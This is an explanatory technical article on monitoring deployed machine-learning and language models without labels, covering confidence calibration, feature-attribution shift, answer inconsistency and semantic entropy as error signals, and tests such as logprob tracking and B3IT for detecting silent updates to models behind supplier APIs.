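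### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Operators can estimate a model's accuracy from its average confidence, so an average of 84% would suggest that the model is right 84% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. Calibration corrects this using labelled data from before deployment. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to make average confidence match accuracy. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new cases above that threshold.

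Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that applying the same confidence correction to every class can go wrong when some classes are rare. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 patients healthy, with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 50 ill, with 80% confidence and 95% accuracy. Its average confidence is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from every prediction corrects the average confidence but lowers the confidence of "ill" predictions to 76%, further below their true accuracy. At a clinic where the model labels half the patients ill, the estimated accuracy would be 83.5%. If predictions for each class are as accurate there as before, the true accuracy is 92.5%, and the apparent drop is a false alarm.

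MOVAL, a method from Li and colleagues, calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. They evaluated it on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, mostly involving changes in how images are acquired. In real-world classification, it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with existing methods. MOVAL still relies on calibration done before deployment, so if confident predictions become wrong, as in the savings example, the estimated accuracy rises as the true accuracy falls.

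Confidence scores also don't reveal when a model has started to give the same answer to everything. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with the diversity of predicted classes. It recommends the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of a matrix of predicted probabilities, with a row for each case and a column for each class. If a model assigns 100 cases evenly to ten classes with complete confidence, the norm is 31.6. If it assigns them all to one class with the same confidence, the norm is 10. With this measure, *less* spread across cases is the warning sign. The paper found that the norm estimated accuracy well across many models and datasets, including under moderate class imbalance. But a real change in the mix of classes, such as an outbreak that gives most patients the same disease, would also lower the norm.

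Other methods estimate performance by adapting old labelled cases to match the new data, which requires an assumption about what changed. Leest and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong assumption using the music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users changed, and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, as they apply it, assumes that the recorded values changed while the users stayed the same, so it pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification performance that runs from 0 to 1:

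| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data-matching step failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was correct, but did worse than assuming no change when the assumption was wrong. Leest and colleagues' method models both causes and was usually more accurate than either. But in a twelve-week demonstration, it missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled.

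### Monitoring feature attributions

A feature attribution measures how much one input pushed a particular prediction up or down. For a model that adds up weighted features, the attribution of feature j is

βⱼ · (xⱼ − average xⱼ)

where βⱼ is the feature's weight. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes comparing the attributions for new data with those for the training data. A classifier tries to tell the two sets apart, and an AUC well above 0.5 indicates what the thesis calls explanation shift.

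Monitoring attributions removes one source of false alarms. If a loan model gives postcodes zero weight, a change in where applicants live does not affect the attributions unless other features change with it, but an input detector that monitors postcodes would raise an alarm. Attributions can also reveal changes that do not show up in the distribution of scores. If applicants' incomes fall and their savings rise, the two effects on the scores may cancel out, while the attributions for both features change.

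Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than methods based on distribution shift, on both synthetic and real data. Detecting a change in behaviour is a weaker result than detecting harm. Like other label-free signals, attributions miss concept drift, and they can also change when the model is doing well. For example, if a bank attracts richer applicants, the attributions for income will shift even if the model scores these applicants more accurately than the old ones.

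## Repeated and reworded questions: does inconsistency in language models signal error?

An operator can measure a language model's variance by asking it the same question repeatedly. If the model has learned the answer, it should give that answer every time, whereas guesses should differ from run to run. Inconsistency could therefore help identify individual wrong answers. It could also be used to monitor the model, if average inconsistency over many questions rises as the model gets worse. This second use needs separate evidence, even if inconsistency has been shown to identify wrong answers.

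### Why one question gets several answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token v a score z(v), and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens u, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks a token at random with these probabilities. If only two tokens are likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.3. Small chances of a different token add up over a long answer. With 20 such choices at 0.3, only about half of runs would take the higher-scoring token every time.

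Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs. This happens because computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A model's scores for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

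These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true.

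Fixing the random seed removes variation from sampling, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it does not remove variation from batching. Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the order of additions independent of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 texts matched, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput for a whole batch when one request in it needed this treatment. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt the method, but an operator cannot assume a supplier uses it.

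Moving a model to different hardware can also change its answers, and sometimes its test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The 9.15-point figure is partly due to the small number of problems, and on a 500-problem test the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. A team that reran a small benchmark after a hardware change could therefore easily mistake rounding differences for degradation.

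### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

A trigger for rising inconsistency has to allow for this normal variation. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured it for two small models by running each prompt 20 or 30 times. The prompts asked for summaries, advice, short poems, descriptions in a given style and tightly specified outputs. The table gives the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, then the average word overlap between two answers (the number of words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either).

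| Prompt and temperature | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, 0 | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.97 |
| Reworded, 0 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.79 |
| Identical, 0.7 | 0.99 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.47 |
| Reworded, 0.7 | 1.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.40 |

At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, so a monitor that counts distinct texts could not register an increase. The count also depends on the number of runs. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared 78 times in 1,000 runs, so two randomly chosen runs would differ at least 92% of the time. Yet the experiment produced only 80 distinct texts, a fraction of 0.08, which is lower than either model's fraction at zero temperature and would wrongly suggest greater consistency. The fraction can be compared between months only if the number of runs stays the same.

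How many runs are enough? Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, sets out a protocol for audits that count the brands a language model recommends. The auditor sends an identical prompt repeatedly to a fixed version of a model, scores each answer, and separates the variance between repeated answers from the variance due to wording, model and date. A small pilot then determines the number of runs, n. If V is the variance between questions and R is the variance between repeated answers to one question, the reliability of the averages is

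G = V / (V + R/n)

A reliability of 0.8 requires n = 4R/V runs. For 250 questions put to three models, including GPT-5.2, V was 0.414 and R was 0.080 (on a logarithmic scale), so one run was enough. But for five versions of a single gift question, reliability at five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The versions may have differed very little, which would leave little for the audit to measure.

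High reliability in this sense lets an auditor tell questions apart, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor can detect a change in the answers to one question. In Żatuchin's simulations, comparing five runs with five others detected a large difference in brand counts only 15% to 19% of the time. (A large difference here means that an answer from one set would name more brands than an answer from the other about 74% of the time, ignoring ties.) Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs on each side. When results were pooled across 24 combinations of prompt and model, with five runs for each, the simulated test detected even a medium-sized difference 97% of the time.

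Żatuchin's protocol warrants some caution. Its first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the second withdrew that advice because the underlying figures came from a synthetic data generator. All five original datasets come from Żatuchin's research group, and an affiliated company sells a product that uses the protocol.

### Rewording the question

Testers can check whether a model's answer depends on irrelevant details of the input by rewording the question, reordering its parts or changing its format without changing its meaning. Repeating the exact prompt does not reveal this. For the bank's application summaries, testers might replace "income" with "earnings", list the payslips in reverse order, or supply them as a table instead of sentences.

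A rewrite can easily change a question's meaning, so a person has to check that the versions are equivalent. Reversing the order of payslips is harmless if each one has a date, but otherwise it could make a rising income look like a falling one. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), GPT-5 produced variants of factual questions, and people then had to accept, correct or reject each one.

Testers also need several runs of each wording. Suppose one wording leads a model to call an income "steady" in 90% of runs and another in 50%. Coding "steady" as 1 and anything else as 0, the total variance over both wordings splits into two parts:

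0.21 (total) = 0.17 (average variance within a wording) + 0.04 (variance between wordings)

A model that said "steady" 70% of the time for both wordings would have the same total variance of 0.21, all of it from sampling. A tester who ran ten wordings once each could not distinguish a model that is sensitive to wording from one that is random. In Nicholson's experiment, synonyms and rephrasing more than doubled the fraction of distinct texts at a temperature of zero. Wording clearly affected the text, but its effect on meaning is less clear, because a model may just repeat a synonym from its prompt.

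### Comparing meanings instead of words

Exact matching treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, and word overlap treats them as half the same. Embedding similarity, which converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists, handles rewording better. But it may rate "the income is steady" and "the income is not steady" as similar, since they share a topic and most of their words.

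Semantic entropy avoids some of these problems by grouping answers by meaning before it measures their spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question. A language model then judges whether each answer implies the other, and two answers go into the same group only if the implication holds in both directions. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

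H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

With natural logarithms, ten answers that split seven to three give

H = −0.7 · log 0.7 − 0.3 · log 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.69 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

Like the other label-free measures, semantic entropy ignores the correct answer, so a 10/0 split gives zero even if all ten answers are wrong. (Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights the groups by the probabilities that the model gives to its own text, but counting answers worked about as well.)

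They break an answer several sentences long into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer those questions again. The bank would need a similar method for its summaries, because two summaries can agree about an applicant's income but disagree about the applicant's debts.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, that answer is missing from 35% of ten-sample sets, and the measured entropy is then zero. *SENECA* (2026) is one method that tries to correct for missing answers. Without a correction, the average estimate depends on the sample size. For a model that splits evenly between two answers, the true entropy is 0.69, but the average estimate is 0.58 with five samples and 0.64 with ten. A team that switched from five samples to ten would see measured inconsistency rise by about 11% even if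 the model had not changed.

A similar bias affects the simplest measure of consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, because the split is usually uneven. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by finding the most common answer in half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half.

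### Does inconsistency pick out wrong answers?

In the original tests, Farquhar and colleagues ran models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic problems. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. AUROC, the AUC used earlier, is here the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher entropy than a random right one.

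A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 is useful but misses many errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers would catch about 31% of wrong ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 40% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

Results vary more in later tests. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 measures of uncertainty on 539 questions that each had a single correct answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, close to the original result. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. There, semantic entropy scored 0.77 on one set of questions but 0.54 on another, which is within the margin of error of chance. Inconsistency therefore often helps predict error, but operators would have to measure how well it does so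 for their own model and questions.

### The same wrong answer every time

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors separately. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the zero-temperature answer all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54.

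The low scores largely follow from the definition. Self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so the method tends to rate those right answers as riskier. How common these errors are matters more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its false answers on one dataset. The share for which all ten outputs had the same meaning, whatever their wording, would be at least as high.

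Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This shift weakens the detector because its overall AUROC is an average over all wrong answers. If the AUROC is 0.90 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC is 0.85 when 12% of errors are self-consistent and 0.68 when half are. Inconsistency could therefore become a worse guide to the remaining errors after an operator upgrades to a more accurate model.

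Wang and colleagues found the same problem in commercial models from early 2026 when they sampled 50 answers per question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in 83.5% of samples on average, but that answer was right for only 48.2% of questions.

Models can also give consistent but unreliable answers to ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* removed essential context from its questions so that no interpretation was more likely than another. The five models in the main test asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of them never did. They usually settled on one interpretation, and uncertainty was lower for these answers than for ordinary wrong ones. For example, if a bank employee asked for an applicant's "income last year" without specifying the calendar or tax year, ten matching replies would not show which one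 the employee meant.

Comparing different models catches some of these mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which another company's 14-billion-parameter model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the internal activity of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Adding the second model improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested. An operator would need some labelled answers to train such a classifier.

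### Different answers that are all acceptable

Inconsistency can also be harmless. A model asked to name a desert animal might say "camel" in one run and "scorpion" in the next. If it chooses evenly among N valid answers, its semantic entropy is log N, even though it is never wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured how much this impairs the detector by rewriting its questions so that any one of several answers was right. The table gives the results for semantic entropy. A score of 0 means discarding the most uncertain answers improves accuracy no more than discarding at random, and 1 means doing so removes every wrong answer before any right one.

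| Model | One valid answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The detector's performance fell most on the two most accurate models. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that some smaller models may have learned only one valid answer and so repeat it, while larger ones choose among several. A model could therefore become less consistent because it has learned more valid answers. In a smaller check on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that need only the text of the answers, detection also got worse when questions had several answers or lacked context.

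The grouping step also causes false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Scoring errors can also look like changes in a model. Żatuchin originally counted brand names by searching for strings of letters, and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because the letters "ey" also occur in words such as "they" and "money". A corrected search found the firm in 437 answers, and the total number of brand mentions fell by a quarter. If a company had made that correction halfway through a year of monitoring, its chart would have shown a sudden drop in recommendations even though the model's answers had not changed.

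### From single answers to a trend

A rise in a model's average inconsistency does not necessarily mean that the model is getting worse, even if inconsistency identifies wrong answers fairly well. An AUROC measures how well inconsistency separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones over one period. The error rate also depends on how often consistent answers are wrong, which can change between periods.

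In the following invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions a month, and the monitor classes each answer as consistent or inconsistent.

| | Starting month | After an update | More open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 700 (5% wrong) | 800 (20% wrong) | 500 (5% wrong) |
| Inconsistent answers | 300 (50% wrong) | 200 (50% wrong) | 500 (32% wrong) |
| Average inconsistency | 30% | 20% | 50% |
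| Error rate | 18.5% | 26% | 18.5% |
| AUROC for single answers | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

After the update, the model repeats more of its mistakes, so inconsistency falls while the error rate rises. In the last column, 200 questions with several right answers replace 200 with only one. Inconsistency rises steeply, but the model makes no more mistakes than before. In all three months, an inconsistent answer is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one, so a test on individual answers would not reveal the problem with the trend.

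None of the experiments in this section followed one model through a real decline to see whether its average inconsistency rose. A supplier might also raise inconsistency deliberately. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* trains models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that repeated sampling exposes more errors.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of five models bears indirectly on the question by showing what could happen if a supplier replaced one model with another. They report the consistency figure for Claude. The other consistency figures are upper limits calculated from each model's accuracy and calibration error, and they are exact if consistency exceeds accuracy at every level of consistency.

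| Model on SimpleQA | Most common answer is right | Average share giving that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | up to 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | up to 53% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | up to 78% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | up to 59% |

If the upper limits are close to the true values, switching from GPT-5.4 to Mistral Large would raise consistency by about 25 percentage points and lower accuracy by 8. The switch would look like an improvement on a monitor that tracks inconsistency. The comparison covers different models on one set of questions, so it does not show how often a single model's consistency and accuracy move in opposite directions as that model changes.

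Average inconsistency also misses concept drift that leaves the questions unchanged, as when a fixed model goes on naming a company's former chief executive.

Operators can reduce the noise in monthly comparisons of average semantic entropy by asking the same questions every month. Suppose semantic entropy has a standard deviation of 0.5 between questions and 0.2 between repeated measurements of one question. With 200 new questions each month, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.054. With the same 200 questions, the standard error is 0.02, and changes in the mix of questions can no longer affect the result. A rise would then point to a change in the model, its settings or the way the supplier runs it.

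But someone could also write down the correct answers to a fixed set of 200 factual questions, update them when the facts change, and count the model's mistakes directly. Average inconsistency would be most useful for live questions whose answers nobody has checked, but a change in what users ask can shift that average as easily as a change in the model.

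## Comparing a language model's answers over time: meaning drift and silent updates

An operator who rents a language model from a supplier cannot inspect it, and the supplier can alter or replace it without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists problems this can cause in software built on the model: less accurate answers, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output that other programs can no longer read. The operator can look for such changes by asking the same questions at intervals and comparing the new answers with stored ones.

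### A fixed set of prompts

The bank in the earlier examples might have the model summarise 200 past loan applications in March and store the summaries. Each week it would have the model summarise the same applications again, with the same instructions and settings. Changes in the applicants then can't affect the comparison, and repeating the prompts on the same day shows how much the summaries ordinarily vary between runs.

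*ChatLog* (2023), an early project of this kind, recorded ChatGPT's responses to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. But frequent testing on full benchmarks is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The simplest comparison ignores the text and looks only at what the model did with each request, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between version t and version t + 1 as

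D = share of requests x for which gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)

where g(x) is the type of outcome. This is a disagreement rate between two versions of one system. As *RADE* points out, a value above zero is not itself a failure, because the new outcomes may be better. D also stays at zero if the model still answers but now calls a driver's income "steady" instead of "irregular". To catch that, the operator has to compare the content of the answers.

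Even then, the comparison misses concept drift, because the stored answers do not change when the right ones do.

### Embedding distance

*SAHOO* (2026) uses embeddings, the lists of numbers introduced earlier, to measure the drift of a response from its baseline as

distance = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the two lists. Identical texts score 0, and texts whose embeddings are at right angles score 0.5.

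A crude embedding that counts words makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If neither text repeats a word, cos θ is the number of shared words divided by √(n₁ · n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words in the two texts. Suppose the stored answer is "The application is approved".

| New answer | Shared words | cos θ | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The application is not approved" | 4 | 0.89 | 0.05 | Reversed |
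| "Yes, we can offer this loan" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Unchanged |

The reversal scores a tenth as much as the harmless rewording, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the rewording. The problem is worse for longer answers, since adding "not" to a text of 100 different words moves it by only 0.0025. In practice, embeddings come from trained neural networks, which would represent "approved" and "offer this loan" as related. But they may still give opposite statements similar embeddings, as with "steady" and "not steady" in the previous section.

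When an answer contains a decision, the operator can extract and compare the decision instead. Nicholson points to agreement measures that treat two responses as equal if they give the same answer in different words. A free-form summary of an applicant has no single decision to extract, so someone or something has to read it.

### A judging model

A second language model can read the old and new answers and judge whether the meaning has changed, or whether the new answer is worse. Such a judge can recognise when "not" changes an answer's meaning, but it also makes mistakes. *DART* (2026) compared a judging model with two human annotators on 200 cases, asking whether a retrained model's explanations had become more harmful. The judge missed 20 of the 102 cases the annotators identified and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 98. The misses typically involved implied harm, such as an explanation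 that accepted a bad premise in a matter-of-fact tone.

A judge with those error rates would be unreliable for finding rare changes. If 2% of answers had become worse, it would flag about 17% of all answers, and only about one flag in ten would be correct. It would flag 15% even if no answers had become worse. The operator would need roughly 12,000 answers in each of two periods to distinguish 17% from 15% reliably.

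The judge can also change. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation results, uses a commercial model as its judge, and the supplier may replace that model without notice. Changing the format of the prompt or the response alone moved the judge's AUC by about 0.04 with one model and clearly worsened the judgements of two others. *MOSS* therefore saves the judge's identity and average scores from every run and compares each new run with that history. A sudden drop in the scores would show that the judge or the system it was judging had changed, but not which. Li's monitor separates the two by having the judge regularly regrade answers that people have already graded, since a shift in those grades means the judge has drifted.

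Requesting a specific dated version of a model may not prevent silent updates. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents, and measured how strongly its evaluations shaped the agents' preferences. In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But an updated model would usually still show some variation, and eight exact zeros could also come from a change in output format that broke the scoring software. The paper reports that the procedure and the model's name were checked, which makes a fault in the experimental setup less likely but doesn't rule it out.

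### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The best-known comparison over time shows how hard it is to interpret a change in answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The tasks were maths problems, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require combining several facts, code generation, US medical licensing questions and visual puzzles. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's fall to its becoming less likely to reason step by step when told to. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

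*Test Before You Deploy* cites the coding result as a drop "without any version change", which is misleading because Chen and colleagues compared two versions with different dates. Their study is evidence that updates can greatly change a model's behaviour, but not that the supplier altered a version it had promised to keep fixed.

Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that some of the tests did not measure ability. The study's original test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. A change in the model's default guess would therefore look like a collapse in ability. The figures of 84% in March and 51% in June come from a revised test that includes composite numbers. If half the numbers are composite, a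 model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so guessing could explain the June result but not the March one. The revised test suggests that GPT-4 did get worse at this task with this prompt, but by much less than the original test implied.

The objection to the coding result was that correct code could fail the test. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted an answer as a failure unless the entire text ran unedited. Whether this change was degradation depends on how the code is used. A programmer copying the code out of a chat window would hardly notice, but software that ran each answer automatically would have stopped working.

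The changes are too large to be chance, even if both objections are correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. Changes of 33 and 42 percentage points are well above those rates. The same paper lists several later studies of drift in deployed models and notes that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

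### Detecting an unannounced change

Researchers have since developed tests to detect very small changes cheaply. Most of these tests check only whether two batches of output could have come from the same model, not whether the answers are good.

Logprob tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, uses the probabilities that some suppliers return along with each token. The operator sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the operator collects ten samples in each period and averages them. If ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the averages for token i, and there are m tokens, the test statistic is

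S = (1/m) · Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

As with MMD, shuffling the samples sets the threshold for an alarm.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They tested how well three methods could tell the copies from the originals, using ten samples per prompt from each model.

| Method | What it compares | New samples per test | AUC |
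|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 10 | 0.92 |
| 100 algebra questions | Share of correct answers to each question | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| Two-sample test on answers | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 250 | 0.67 |

The two-sample test in the last row is a form of MMD applied to answers instead of inputs. Random sampling makes the answers vary so much that a small change in the model is hard to detect.

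Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. It would also miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a supplier shortening its answers at busy times. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned probabilities.

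A later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the first token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. By the temperature formula given earlier, two tied tokens are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose a tiny update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change too small to detect without a huge sample. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the model practically stops giving the other token. If a prompt has a clear favourite, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature. Near-ties therefore make small updates easier to detect, although they also make answers unstable from run to run, as described in the previous section.

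To find such prompts, the operator sends many short inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The operator then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and each later check takes three new samples per prompt. With these 15 queries, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on a larger set of altered models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost, about $2 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

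The false-alarm rate depends on how the operator turns the samples into an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise one whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. If k tokens are equally likely, the chance of a false alarm for one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ¹ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new samples. With two tokens, 50 old samples and ten new ones, this is 0.2%. With three new samples it is 25%, because three fair coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, and across five prompts the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 76%. The experiments therefore averaged the differences over the prompts instead of using the simple rule.

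If the model's weights are public, the operator can also compare the supplier's answers with those of a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ranks the supplier's responses against the copy's. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test's queries resemble ordinary traffic, so it is hard for a dishonest supplier to recognise them and route them to the real model, whereas a lone "x" sent every hour would be easier to spot.

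### What the tests found in live services

Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking hourly on 189 live services from ten suppliers for over four months. They flagged a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms, because a test at the 5% level would have raised about 440 false alarms a year for each service. They found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. None of the 19 OpenAI services showed a change.

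Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the strict threshold missed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two others declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably harmless, because the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, as would happen after a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens to text.

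B3IT's live trial covered 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has outside confirmation, because the supplier Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

The test cannot show whether a replacement like that made the answers better or worse. More detailed drift scores do not show this reliably either. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) computes two measures of drift for models behind a supplier's interface, and the two can disagree about which version has drifted more. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether drift on an individual question predicts that the new version will get it wrong after the old one got it right. On one set of programming problems, a change in the probability of the new answer's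 text predicted these errors with a score of 0.80 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where 0.5 is chance. For the next update, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the same signal scored 0.59, which was within the margin of error of chance, so an operator who had calibrated it on the first update would have trusted it too much.

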